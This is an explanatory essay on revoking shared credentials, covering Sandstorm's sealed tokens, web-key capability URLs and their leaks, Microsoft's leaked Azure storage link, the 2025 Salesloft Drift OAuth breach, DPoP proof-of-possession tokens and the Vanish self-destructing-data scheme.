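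Suppose Alice's newsletter is a grain that Bob is allowed to edit, and he wants it to print upcoming events from his calendar, which is another grain. Sandstorm's guide for app developers describes how he would set this up. The newsletter app requests a calendar without naming one. Sandstorm then shows Bob a menu called the Powerbox, and he gives permission by picking his calendar. His browser receives a claim token, which works only in his current session.

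When the app's server exchanges the claim token for a live capability, it lists the permissions that Bob must have on the newsletter for the connection to continue, in this case permission to write. The events go into Alice's newsletter, so without this condition Bob could keep adding text to it by editing his calendar after Alice had removed him as an editor.

A live capability will not survive a restart, so the app calls `save()`. In its schema for app developers, Sandstorm (2014) specifies that the app gets back a random token. The app can't save an outside capability by calling the calendar directly, because the supervisor blocks such calls. Behind the scenes, the calendar's supervisor obtains an identifier for the events list from the calendar app and calls `makeToken`. In the schema for the platform's own components, Sandstorm (2014) gives this call three inputs: the identifier, the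 owner of the token, and a list of membrane requirements. A membrane requirement is a condition that has to remain true for the token to work. The result, in simplified form, is a record like this:

```
the newsletter app keeps    a random token
Sandstorm keeps             a record, found by the SHA-256 hash of the token
    refers to               the events list in Bob's calendar
    owner                   the newsletter grain
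    requirement             Bob has "write" permission on the newsletter
```

Sandstorm looks up the record by a hash of the token, which is the precaution that Madden later suggested for Swiss numbers.

The newsletter grain shuts down overnight. The next morning the app passes its token to `restore`. Sandstorm checks that the newsletter grain owns the token, has the calendar's supervisor restore the events list, and attaches the requirement to the new live capability. An earlier version of the design passed the list of requirements to the supervisor. The developers removed that step because a supervisor cannot observe whether a requirement still holds. The part of Sandstorm that tracks people's permissions has to monitor the requirements.

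At noon Alice removes Bob as an editor, so the requirement is no longer met. A revocation observer, which watches for this, drops the handles registered with it, and the live connection ends. The app still has its token, unchanged, but Sandstorm refuses the app's next call to `restore`.

A membrane would let the token through, just as it would the captp string Carol wrote out. Unlike with Carol's string, though, the platform recorded the membrane's condition when it issued the token, and it applies that condition whenever someone presents the token.

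The app might try to get around this by restoring the capability while the token still works, then saving it again to get a second token. The schema handles this case with `makeChildToken`, which creates a token that depends on an earlier one. The calendar's supervisor records which token the live capability came from and supplies it as the parent. Revoking the parent also disables the child and any children of its own. A requirement can also make a token depend on another token being valid, or on a particular user still being an administrator.

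Giving the token to an accomplice in another grain wouldn't help the app either, because `restore` fails when called from a grain that doesn't own the token. Sandstorm filled in the owner itself, so the app couldn't name the accomplice as owner.

Sandstorm also has a version of the membrane for apps that send capabilities between people, such as a chat program. A call named `shareCap` wraps a capability and returns the wrapper and a link object that can revoke it. If the original capability can be saved, so can the wrapper and the link. If the link could not be saved, a restart could leave Alice unable to revoke a saved wrapper that is still in use.

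### Tokens without an owner

Some Sandstorm tokens have no owner. People use them to connect programs outside Sandstorm, such as a client on a laptop, and the platform calls them webkeys. An app can't restore a webkey directly, because a developer could then build one into an app and give it a connection that no user had approved. A user has to paste the webkey into the Powerbox. (The schema mentions a temporary exception, which let apps exchange webkeys for live capabilities until the Powerbox was ready.)

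Sandstorm tries to keep these tokens away from apps. It displays a new token in a frame that the app can't read. When a client sends a request, Sandstorm checks the token and removes it before passing the request to the app. These measures don't protect a token once someone publishes it.

Weisz (2025), in *forSharingAccidentally*, reports that several Sandstorm apps had led users to share access to their grains by accident. One was Hummingbird, which counts the visitors to a website. Each page of the site contains an API token that lets the visitor's browser report the visit, and anyone can find the token in the page's source. Every Sandstorm API token also worked as a sharing link, although the documentation implied that this was true only if the app had chosen an option for sharing. Unless the app restricted the token to a narrower role, the link opened the whole grain with the permissions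 of the user who had created the token. Hummingbird defined a suitable role but never applied it to the token.

A stranger could therefore open the grain and watch the site's current visitors, including their approximate locations. Weisz judged the exposure limited. The grain did not show visitors' internet addresses or past visits, though 911 locations in the app's database each corresponded to a single address. Sandstorm's own installation script contained a second app's token, which gave access to error reports with no information identifying users.

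Nobody had stolen anything, and the tokens worked as Sandstorm had designed them to. Sandstorm's *http apis* documentation warns that API tokens and sharing tokens are "essentially the same." Owner sealing could not have helped, because the token had to work in every visitor's browser, but a narrower role would have. Weisz advised users of the repaired apps to update them, revoke the old tokens and create new ones. Hummingbird's author had not yet been reached, so its users could only revoke their tokens and stop using the app. The project also decided to reject new apps that do not state a role for each such token.

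### Keys from other services

All of these remedies depend on Sandstorm having issued the token, because Sandstorm then has a record it can mark as disabled and receives every attempt to use the token. But the mail key that somebody pasted into the newsletter notes was issued by a bulk-mail company. Sandstorm stores it as forty characters of text in a document, so there is no record to attach a requirement to. If Bob uses the key after Alice removes him, his request goes to the mail company, which doesn't know about the newsletter grain and has no reason to refuse.

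Sandstorm can still limit what its own apps do with such a key. A grain has no general access to the internet unless a user grants it through the Powerbox, so an app that finds the key in the notes may be unable to reach the mail company. But Bob can read the key in the notes and use it to send the mailing from his own computer.

The method would extend to outside services if they kept the same kind of record. The mail company would have to issue a separate key for the newsletter, note that the key depends on Bob's permission there, and learn from Sandstorm when that permission ends. Sandstorm's schema reserves a type of owner for parties on the public internet, who would have to identify themselves when they restore a reference. That type is still a placeholder, with a note to fill it in once somebody has defined the protocol.

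## Links that grant access: web-keys and Microsoft's leaked storage link

Sandstorm's webkeys share their name with an older kind of link that works for anyone who has it. Close (2008), in *Web-key*, proposed that a web application should give every permission its own secret address. Tyler Close worked at Hewlett-Packard Labs. In 1999 he had released the first version of Waterken, a web server that aimed to bring the security of E's network protocol to the ordinary web. A web-key looks like this:

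```
example.com/app/#mhbqcmmva5ja3
```

The 13 characters after the "#" encode a random 64-bit number, which serves the same purpose as a Swiss number in E. Only the application can check whether a number is genuine, so an attacker has to send every guess to the application. Close considered an application that has issued a million keys and can answer one request per millisecond. An attacker who used all of its capacity would need 292 years for an even chance of finding one key.

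His main argument for web-keys was that one string both names a thing and gives permission to use it. Suppose Alice has a friend's contact details in her web-mail account and wants the friend to keep them up to date. If a password protects the account, she has to share the password, which also opens her mail, or hope that the service lets her create a second account with limited rights. With web-keys, she sends the friend a link to that one entry. A program that needs to read one mail folder gets a link to that folder and can't use it to send mail in her name.

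Web-keys also prevent a version of the confused deputy. Suppose the mail service has a page for setting a forwarding address, at a URL anyone can guess. While logged in, Alice visits a hostile site containing a form filled in with the attacker's email address. A script submits the form to the mail service, her browser attaches her login cookie, and the service starts forwarding her mail to the attacker. The cookie is an example of ambient authority, which a program has because of where it runs or which user it runs as, rather than because someone gave it a reference. If the forwarding page's URL were a web-key, the attacker couldn't write the form without knowing the key.

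### Why the secret goes after the "#"

When someone clicks a link, the browser may send the new site the address of the previous page in the request's Referer header. If the web address of an email Alice is reading contains a secret, and she clicks a link in that email, the other site's operator could receive the secret and use it to read the email. But the web's rules forbid browsers from including anything after the "#" in this header, and Close found that the browsers he tested at the time commonly followed this rule.

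Browsers don't send that part of the address to the application's own server either, so Close needed another way to deliver the key:

1. The browser requests the address up to the "#". The server returns a nearly empty page, which is the same for every key.
2. A script on the page reads the key from the address in the browser.
3. The script sends the server a second request, with the key in it, over an encrypted connection.
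4. The server returns the email, and the script displays it.

The browser can store the empty page, so later visits need only one request.

Standards documents of the time advised against putting secrets in addresses, because browsers, bookmark files and logs keep copies of them. Close replied that encryption hides the key from intermediaries on the network, and that users can encrypt their bookmarks. The second request sends the key to the server, where a log may record it, but he expected developers to control their own logs and remove the keys.

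By default, browsers now send other sites a Referer header that names only the site the user came from, but links can still leak in the other ways.

### How secret links leak

*Good Practices for Capability URLs*, from the architecture group of the web standards body W3C, gives advice on any link protected only by its secrecy, including password-reset links, private calendar addresses and links to edit a poll. W3C sees the same advantage in these links as Close did. Someone arranging a meeting between several organisations can send a link to one person in each, who forwards it to the right colleagues, and nobody needs an account.

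But people can read a link off a screen during a presentation. Browsers save it in their history, which some services copy to other machines. Some browsers send visited addresses to a central service that checks for fraudulent sites. Email providers and link shorteners also handle the link on its way to the recipient. If any of these copies reaches a search engine, the private page can turn up in search results.

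Scripts from other companies are a particular problem for web-keys because a script running in a page can read the whole address, including the part after the "#". Van Kesteren (2014) wrote during W3C's discussions that capability URLs "leak like crazy" unless developers are careful. His example was a page that loads jQuery, a common script library, from Google's servers, which would let Google learn every secret address. He still thought the links were a great idea, but one that needed new browser features. Noah Mendelsohn, whom Meijer (2014) quotes, thought that encouraging them at all was a mistake because the web "is not in general designed to preserve such URL secrecy."

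AI chatbots are a recent example of links leaking through scripts. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots and recorded what their browser sent. Fifteen of the sites passed the conversation's address or identifier to at least one outside company. Standard advertising and analytics scripts report the current page's address by default, so installing one is enough to share it.

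When a chatbot sends a conversation's link to an outside company, the link is a bearer credential if it opens the conversation without a login. If a login is required, the link only identifies the conversation. According to IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026), Grok and Perplexity sent links with weak access control to trackers such as Meta's. The researchers call their findings preliminary and do not report that any tracker opened a conversation.

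Security tools leak links as well. Email providers and company gateways often forward suspicious links to public scanning services, which may publish them in their reports, so a link can leak even if its recipient does nothing except receive the email. In *The Silent Spill*, Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues (2026) collected 6.1 million web addresses from such services, web archives and sites where people paste text. They found 12,331 possible leaks, including 26 live password-reset links and 12 open sessions for signing contracts. About one in eight of the possible leaks they checked by hand were false alarms.

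In August 2026, Thierry asked a capability mailing list for comments on a new format for secret links (*Bearer URIs RFC*). Alan Karp, who had used Waterken in his own projects, replied that too many systems log information "they're explicitly told not to log." A task force he was on, which dealt with the safety of AI agents, had ruled out bearer tokens for this reason.

### Expiry and revocation

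An owner who suspects a leak may find it hard to confirm. An early W3C draft points out that a thief's request looks like anyone else's, apart from clues such as the network address it came from. Cancelling the link also cuts off everyone who was using it properly. W3C therefore suggests generating a separate link for each person or group, as Mungi did with passwords, so that the owner can cancel one without affecting the others.

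Expiry limits the damage from leaks that nobody notices. W3C gives the example of a password-reset link that expires after 15 minutes, though a determined attacker might still intercept and use it in time. Watson (2014) suggested two hours or a week as possible lifetimes, and wanted the advice to treat expiry separately from one-time use. A link that expires after a week can still be used many times before then.

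Many services ignore this advice. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026), a study of links in text messages, identified 177 services that exposed personal data, and at 172 of them the root cause was a link that worked for anyone who had it. Every link that the researchers validated was still active when they visited it in July 2025, after the occasion for which the service had sent it. A dead link would presumably not have counted as an exposure, which helps explain why all of them were active.

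### The storage link on GitHub

Microsoft's AI researchers made a more serious mistake with a link of this kind. They published code and models for image recognition on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and told readers to download the models from a link to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The security company Wiz discovered that the link gave access to much more than the models.

Azure calls such a link a shared access signature, or SAS. Its terms are written into the link, together with a signature that proves them genuine. In simplified form, the terms of this one were:

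```
covers       the whole storage account
permits      full control, including overwriting and deleting
expires      6 October 2051
signature    computed from the terms above and the account key
```

The account key is a secret that gives full access to the storage account. When a request arrives, Azure recomputes the signature from the terms and the key. If the result matches the signature in the link, Azure allows whatever the terms allow. Changing the expiry date therefore invalidates the link, but anyone with an exact copy can use it.

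According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the account held 38 terabytes of private data in addition to the models. The data included backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. An attacker could also have replaced the models with versions that ran hostile code when loaded, because their file format allows this. Neither company reports that anyone did this.

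Microsoft (2023) describes the incident more mildly. It confirms that the backups and messages were exposed, but doesn't say how much data was involved or mention that visitors could overwrite files. It says that the leak exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. This is hard to reconcile with Wiz's report of passwords to Microsoft services, unless the passwords no longer worked or Microsoft changed them in time. Microsoft doesn't say whether either was the case.

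The researchers first put the link on GitHub in July 2020, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. The day after it expired, somebody replaced it with one that would last thirty years. The expiry date had made somebody reconsider the link, as intended, but the quickest way to repair the broken download was to choose a date so distant that it would never break again.

Close explained in 2008 how this kind of mistake can go unnoticed, when he criticised Amoeba's capabilities. Amoeba let a program derive a weaker capability from a stronger one, and both worked for the tasks they had in common. If a programmer sent the stronger one by accident, an honest recipient would use it for the intended task and notice nothing. Likewise, anyone who followed the instructions on GitHub got the models they wanted, so they had no reason to suspect that Microsoft's link allowed anything else.

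### Why Microsoft could not cancel just one link

An application can cancel a web-key by deleting its record of the number, as a vat does with a Swiss number. This kind of SAS works without a record. The user's browser downloads the account key and computes the signature itself, so Azure has no record of the link until somebody uses it, and an administrator can't get a list of the links in circulation from Azure. Usage logs show only the links that people use, and the owner has to enable and pay for logging on each storage account.

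Microsoft also had a system that searched its public code for exposed secrets. The system found this link, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive.

Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft revoked it two days later. Microsoft doesn't say exactly how. According to Wiz, the only way to revoke such a link is to replace the account key, which also disables every other link signed with that key. Redell's procedure of changing an object's identifier had the same drawback. Any passwords and keys in the backups would still have needed replacing, each at the service that issued it, because closing the storage account would not affect any copy somebody had already downloaded.

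Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* now advises customers to avoid such links where they can and have programs identify themselves through Entra ID, the company's system of accounts. For cases that still need a link, it recommends the user delegation SAS, which a user signs with a temporary key obtained through their Entra account. The link never grants more access than its creator has, so removing the creator's access to the storage also disables the link. An older kind, the service SAS, can refer to a stored access policy, a record of the link's terms that Azure keeps and the owner can edit or delete.

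| Kind of link | Longest life | How the owner ends it early | What else stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account SAS, the kind on GitHub | No fixed limit | Replace the account key | All links signed with that key, and programs that use it |
| Service SAS with a stored access policy | Set by the policy | Delete or change the policy | Other links that refer to the policy |
| User delegation SAS | Seven days | Revoke the temporary key, or remove its creator's access | Other links that depend on the same key or access |

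The stored policy restores a record that the owner can cancel, which the signed link lacked. Microsoft's *Manage access with stored access policies* says that deleting a policy takes effect immediately, but that a container, which is roughly a folder, can have only five policies. An owner who wants to be able to cut off each borrower separately can therefore lend a container to at most five of them. Revoking a user delegation SAS can take longer because Azure keeps temporary copies of the keys and access rights that it checks, according to Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS*.

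*Restrict usage of user delegation SAS to an Entra ID identity* (ellievail, 2026) announced a preview of a newer version that a thief can't use, because each link names its intended user, who has to log in first. This resembles sealing a saved reference in Cap'n Proto, and it gives up the convenience that Close wanted, since the recipient now needs an account.

None of these links would have suited the researchers well, because they wanted strangers to be able to download the models for years. A link naming one user would have shut out everyone else, and a seven-day link would have expired after a week. Wiz's advice to use a separate storage account for external sharing would have suited them better. If the account had held only the models and the link had been read-only, the link would have exposed only what Microsoft was already giving away.

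### The same link behind a membrane

If Bob had read the instructions on GitHub through Alice's membrane, he would have received the storage link as plain text, like the mail key in the newsletter notes. Turning off the switch would have stopped him from reading the instructions again, but the link would still have given him full control of the Azure storage account. Alice could have ended that access only if she had also controlled the account.

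A membrane can help if it never gives users the secret string. Tahoe-LAFS is a storage system in which strings like web-keys give access to files, and its developers acknowledged in 2016 that users had no reliable way to revoke a string after sharing it. Card (2016), in *capability revocation etc*, described a membrane his company was building to deal with this. Users would ask for files by ordinary names. The membrane would check each request against a list of permissions, use the secret string on the user's behalf, and return the file. Alice could then cut Bob off by removing him from the list, because he would never have had the string. The drawbacks are that every request has to go through the membrane and Bob can no longer give a colleague access just by forwarding a link.

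## Stolen integration tokens: the Salesloft Drift breach of 2025

Companies often let one online service use another on their behalf. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, had a chat assistant called Drift on its own site for visitors to contact it. It kept its support cases in Salesforce, a service for storing customer records, and had connected Drift to Salesforce. A company called Salesloft owned Drift and ran it on Salesloft's own systems, so Cloudflare could not put a membrane around it.

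Such connections usually rely on OAuth, a standard that lets a customer authorise one service to access their account at another without sharing the password. An administrator logs in to Salesforce and approves Drift, and Salesforce issues Drift two strings: an access token and a refresh token. Drift sends the access token with each request, and this token usually expires quickly. The refresh token lasts much longer, and Drift uses it to get new access tokens. An ordinary access token is a bearer credential, so Salesforce will accept it from anyone who has a copy.

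### How the thief got into Salesforce

Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports that Mandiant, a security firm Salesloft hired, found that an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and downloaded code from it. The intruder then got into Drift's systems at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services.

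A thief took data from customers' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August 2025, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an advisory from Google's threat intelligence group. The thief counted the records in the accounts and then exported large amounts of them. The thief did not need a flaw in Salesforce's software, because the stolen tokens were genuine. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

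The revocation on 20 August did not cover every token the thief had. Drift could also connect to customers' email, and on 9 August the thief had used email tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft had at first said customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Google's investigators confirmed the email thefts on 28 August, and Google then revoked the email tokens.

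Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys instead of OAuth. Salesloft could invalidate every customer's OAuth tokens by replacing the client keys Drift used to identify itself. It could not invalidate the API keys, so it asked customers to revoke each one at the service that had issued it.

Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, escaped the breach because it had configured its Salesforce account to accept connections only from approved network addresses. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), the thief tried a stolen Drift token from an unapproved address and failed, though Salesforce would otherwise have accepted the token. The restriction blocked the thief's route to the issuer, one of the three conditions for a copied string to keep working. Okta would like to restrict all the online services it uses this way, but many of them don't offer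 the setting.

### The keys in the support cases

Google's investigators concluded that the thief mainly wanted credentials. After exporting the records, the thief searched them for passwords, AWS access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a service for storing and analysing data. Support cases are a likely place to find such credentials, because people often paste in their logs and settings when they can't get something to work.

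Cloudflare (2025) describes its own losses in detail. The thief first logged in to its Salesforce account on the evening of 12 August, spent some hours over the next few days learning how it was organised, and on 16 August counted the support cases. The next morning the thief exported the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the evidence. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. It learned of the theft only when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it on 23 August, three days after they had revoked the tokens.

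Revoking the Drift tokens had no effect on the text the thief had already copied, or on any keys in it. Cloudflare wrote tools to search its own copy for strings that matched known formats or looked random, and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. It rotated each token as soon as it was found, between 26 and 29 August. Any that were valid had therefore remained usable for at least nine days after the export and at least six days after the Drift tokens stopped working. Cloudflare found no suspicious activity involving the 104 tokens.

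Cloudflare could rotate these tokens because it had issued them. If a customer had pasted in a password for another company's service, Cloudflare could only advise the customer to change it. The figure of 104 excludes such credentials, which are also harder to find because a password may look like an ordinary word. Elastic, another Drift customer, found a small number of emails containing potentially valid credentials in an inbox the thief had accessed, and it notified the affected customers.

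Thieves and defenders use some of the same tools to look for usable credentials. On 9 August, before the thief entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account, somebody used a program called TruffleHog to test a Cloudflare customer's token, which no longer worked. Cloudflare does not know where the token came from, but it may have come from another Drift customer. Google's advisory recommends TruffleHog to victims searching for secrets in their own data.

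According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, a criminal group later claimed that it had used secrets from the Drift breach to get into Gainsight, another company whose software connects to Salesforce. The group said it had reached 285 more Salesforce accounts from there.

Gainsight was a victim of the Drift breach, but the rest of the claim is doubtful. Parameswaran, Gainsight's chief technology officer, reports that people claiming to be the attackers gave Mandiant a file of 285 tokens. Salesforce had issued the newest of them in August 2023, and the full set was not in Gainsight's current systems or backups. The investigators could not establish where the tokens had leaked. They might have been in old records that the thief took through Drift, but nobody has shown this.

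### Four credentials out of thousands

Cloudflare had already been attacked through support files in October 2023. According to CRN's *Cloudflare Discloses ‘Limited’ Impact From Okta Breach*, an intruder broke into Okta's support case system and obtained data and credentials belonging to some of Okta's customers. The intruder used a token from Okta to get into Cloudflare's own Okta account. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues report in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that Cloudflare's staff noticed the attack on 18 October and contained it.

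Cloudflare then meant to rotate all of the thousands of leaked credentials, but it missed four, and those were enough for the intruder. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas explain in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that staff had mistakenly believed one service token and three service accounts (accounts for programs instead of people) were no longer in use.

In mid-November the intruder tried to log in to several of Cloudflare's systems and mostly failed. But the service token gave access to the network gateway in front of Cloudflare's Atlassian software, which included its internal wiki and bug database. One of the service accounts had administrator rights in that software. The intruder searched the wiki for words like "secret" and "token," and read tickets about rotating secrets and responding to the Okta breach. From there the intruder reached the company's source code and made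 archives of 76 repositories, which Cloudflare treated as stolen.

On 16 November the intruder also used the administrator account to create a second account, which looked like an ordinary employee's, in case the first was shut down. When Cloudflare discovered the intrusion a week later, it shut down the administrator account at 16:35, but the second account stayed active until staff found it at 17:23. The intruder's remote-control program remained installed until the following day. Revoking a Sandstorm token also disables its child tokens, but Cloudflare staff had to find the second account and disable it separately.

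Cloudflare afterwards replaced every credential in its production systems, more than 5,000, whether or not it had evidence of theft. This was part of a security project that occupied much of its technical staff from late November to early January. Replacing every credential takes a lot of work, but it avoids the need to judge which ones are unused.

### Tokens that need a private key

Rotation happens after a theft, and somebody has to know which credentials to replace. A sender-constrained token avoids this problem because it works only with a private key held by its rightful user. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, also known as RFC 9449 (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), defines the best-known version for OAuth.

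Suppose that Drift and Salesforce had used DPoP. Drift would first create a pair of keys, one public and one private. When it asked for an access token, it would include the public key and a signature made with the private one. Salesforce would tie the token to that public key, for instance by putting a fingerprint of the key in the token. From then on, Drift would have to send a new signed statement, called a proof, with every request. In simplified form, a proof contains:

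```
public key     Drift's public key
request        GET, and the address of the support cases
time           when Drift made the proof
identifier     a random string, different in every proof
token          a hash of the access token
nonce          a recent value chosen by Salesforce (optional)
signature      covers everything above, made with Drift's private key
```

Salesforce would check the signature, compare the public key with the one tied to the token, and check that the proof was recent and matched both the request and the token. A thief with only a copy of the token could not produce a valid proof, and so could not use the copy.

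A thief who also copied a proof could repeat the request at the same address until the proof became too old, which should take seconds or minutes. The server can prevent this by remembering the identifiers it has seen, though that is difficult when many machines answer requests at one address. The signature does not cover the body of a request, so the thief could also send different contents to the same address in that time.

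Mutual TLS builds the check into the encrypted connection. On the ordinary web, only the server has to prove its identity when a connection starts. With mutual TLS, the client must also prove that it has the private key for a certificate, and the issuer ties the token to that certificate. There is no separate proof to copy, and the connection protects the whole message. Fett and colleagues designed DPoP for cases where mutual TLS is impractical, particularly applications that run in a web browser, because browsers make client certificates awkward to use.

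Browser logins have the same weakness as OAuth tokens. After someone logs in, the website gives the browser a cookie, which malicious software can copy. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes Google's remedy. Chrome creates a private key in the computer's security chip, and nobody can export it. The website issues cookies that expire quickly, and Chrome must use the key to get each new one.

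The cookie remains a bearer credential, so a thief can use a stolen copy until it expires. This scheme is weaker than DPoP, which requires a signature on every request, but it is easier for websites to adopt because a site only has to add pages for registering keys and renewing cookies. The rest of the site can keep using cookies as before.

### When the thief controls the client

Okta argued that DPoP prevents the reuse of stolen tokens, which Okta considered the central problem in the Drift breach. Whether DPoP would have prevented it in this case depends on where Drift would have kept its private key. The thief had been inside Drift's own systems and, according to Mandiant's summary, had also taken secrets stored in the settings of running programs. The thief could have taken a private key stored there along with the tokens. Sandstorm's developers gave the same warning about saved references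 sealed to a key that is kept on the same disk.

OAuth already required a service that can keep a secret on its own servers to identify itself when it presents a refresh token, which should have made stolen refresh tokens hard to use. For this reason, DPoP does not tie the refresh tokens of such services to a second key. To use Drift's refresh tokens, a thief would presumably also have needed the client keys that Salesloft later replaced.

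If Drift had kept its private key in a hardware module, the thief could not have copied it. But a thief who controls a program can ask the module for signatures, just as the program does. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that DPoP gives no guarantee once hostile code is running inside the client. A thief can also make proofs in advance by giving them future dates. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who creates proofs on a bank computer and uses them later on another machine, where the bank's controls don't apply.

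The optional nonce is meant to stop this. The server chooses an unpredictable value that clients must include in their proofs, so nobody can prepare a proof before knowing it. Even without a nonce, each proof for reading data contains a hash of one access token, so the proof becomes useless when that token expires.

Hostile code in a browser application can also start a new authorisation in a hidden part of the page and have the server tie the resulting token to the attacker's own key. The attacker can then use this token elsewhere, even after the victim has closed the browser.

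A key in hardware would still have made the Drift thief's work harder. Cloudflare reported that the thief logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account from rented machines at AWS and another hosting company. With DPoP, nonces and a key that could not leave its module, the thief would have needed continuing access to Drift's systems to get signatures. Removing the thief from those systems would have disabled all the copied tokens, even if no one had found them.

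DPoP would probably have made more difference to the keys in the support cases. A customer who pastes a DPoP token into a support case doesn't normally paste the private key too. The thief would have found 104 strings that were useless without keys stored somewhere else. The same applies to an AI agent whose context contains such a token, as long as the harness keeps the private key out of the text. (A credential broker goes further and keeps the token out as well.)

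### Adoption by late 2026

Device-bound browser sessions have spread furthest where one company controls both the browser and the website. In May, Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced that the feature was on by default for Google Workspace users of Chrome on Windows. Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction" in session theft but give no figure, and in April they said a Mac version was still to come.

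It is harder to tell how widely services use DPoP. Okta and its sister product Auth0 supported it by September 2025, but developers who build on them can choose whether to use it. New designs without it continue to appear. *NEBULA* (2026), a specification for refresh tokens, leaves key binding as something developers can add on top, and relies instead on replacing the refresh token each time a client uses it. If an old token turns up again, somebody has probably copied it. This method requires no private keys, but the server may not notice a theft until both the thief and the rightful client have used the same token.

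Agents often connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet. About 29 per cent relied on API keys or other fixed tokens, and 30 per cent used OAuth. The other 41 per cent let anyone use their tools without a credential, so their owners had nothing to revoke. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled seemed to be tests or demonstrations, but one gave access to more than 5,000 internal business records.

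The researchers tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one security flaw in each, which suggests that many developers do not yet implement ordinary OAuth correctly. The agent-safety task force that ruled out bearer tokens was therefore well ahead of common practice. The study does not report how many of the servers used DPoP.

### Token lifetime as a limit on exposure

Expiry is easier to introduce than private keys, because only the issuer has to check it and clients can already renew their tokens. A thief can use a stolen token until it expires or somebody revokes it. If the token lasts for a time *T* and the thief takes it at a random moment in its life, it will work for another *T*/2 on average and *T* at most. The chance that it still works a time *d* after the theft is (*T* − *d*)/*T*, or zero if *d* is longer than *T*.

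Cloudflare's timeline gives a realistic delay of about 109 hours between the thief's first login and the export of the support cases. Suppose the thief had stolen the token just before that login, could not renew it, and met no other obstacle.

| Token lifetime | Average time left at theft | Longest possible | Chance of still working at the export |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 0% |
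| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 35% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 85% |
| No expiry | No limit | No limit | 100% unless revoked |

After the breach, Cloudflare began replacing secrets weekly for the services connected to its Salesforce account. This corresponds to the second row. A one-hour token would have expired before the thief took any support cases. But the export took only three minutes and 22 seconds, so a thief who already knew what to ask for could have completed it within the hour.

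The assumption that the thief could not renew the token is also important, because the Drift thief took refresh tokens as well as access tokens. If a thief can use a refresh token, the short life of an access token hardly matters, and *T* should be the lifetime of the refresh token.

The Gainsight tokens had no time limit. The oldest dated from October 2017, and on 22 October 2025 the attackers tested about 250 of them to see which still worked. If every token had expired after seven days, even the newest would have been useless for more than two years by then. Parameswaran explains that long-lived tokens were normal in the industry because when tokens expire, connections break and users have to log in again. Gainsight now replaces its tokens every few hours, lets each refresh token work only once, and restricts the network addresses they can be used from.

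Only about 66 of the 285 tokens (23 per cent) were still in Gainsight's systems in November 2025, because customers had updated the rest. Yet SiliconANGLE's *Gainsight breach compromises major tech firms' Salesforce instances* (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce accounts. Some of these may have been false alarms, but if most were genuine, Salesforce must have kept accepting many tokens that Gainsight had stopped using.

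## Information already read: self-destructing data and cached repositories

Cloudflare rotated the 104 API tokens in its stolen support cases, so the thief can no longer use them. But the thief still knows what the cases said about problems with customers' systems.

Unlike a credential, knowledge is useful whether or not an issuer accepts it, which is why Miller called it irrevocable. One string can be both a credential and knowledge. If someone steals a password made from a date of birth, the owner can change the password so that the stolen one stops working, but the thief still knows the date of birth.

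Researchers have nevertheless tried to make information expire, usually by handing out only encrypted text and arranging for the key to disappear.

### How Vanish made a key expire

*Vanish* (Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues, University of Washington, 2009) was designed to make an email unreadable everywhere after a set time, even in backups the sender didn't know about. In the paper's example, Ann emails her friend Carla about a possible divorce. Long afterwards, her husband's lawyer gets an archived copy through a court order.

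Ordinary encryption might not protect Ann, because a court could also order her to hand over the key. A company could hold the key for her and destroy it on time, but a court could pressure the company too. Vanish therefore stored keys in a distributed hash table, a database spread across its users' computers. The file-sharing program Vuze had one that ran on about a million computers and deleted each entry after eight hours.

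1. Ann's computer encrypts the email with a new random key.
2. It splits the key into 50 shares, any 45 of which are enough to rebuild it.
3. It stores the shares at random places in the Vuze network and destroys its own copy of the key.
4. Ann sends Carla the encrypted email, along with a number from which Carla's computer can work out where the shares are.
5. If Carla opens the email in time, her computer collects 45 shares, rebuilds the key and displays the text. After eight hours the shares are gone.

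The splitting method, Shamir secret sharing, is simplest when two shares are enough to recover the key. The key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is another point on that line. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the key, but one share reveals nothing about the key because a line through that point could cross the axis at any height. To require more shares, the method uses a curve that takes more points to determine.

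Vanish split each key into shares because single entries in Vuze were unreliable. In tests, about 1 per cent of keys stored whole disappeared early, and about 5 per cent remained long after they should have expired. With 50 shares and a threshold of 45, each kind of failure affected fewer than one message in a thousand.

Geambasu and colleagues assumed that an attacker would not know which email to read until after it had expired. To be ready, the attacker would have to record the whole network continuously, which they estimated would cost more than $860,000 a year.

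### Recording the network for $5,900 a year

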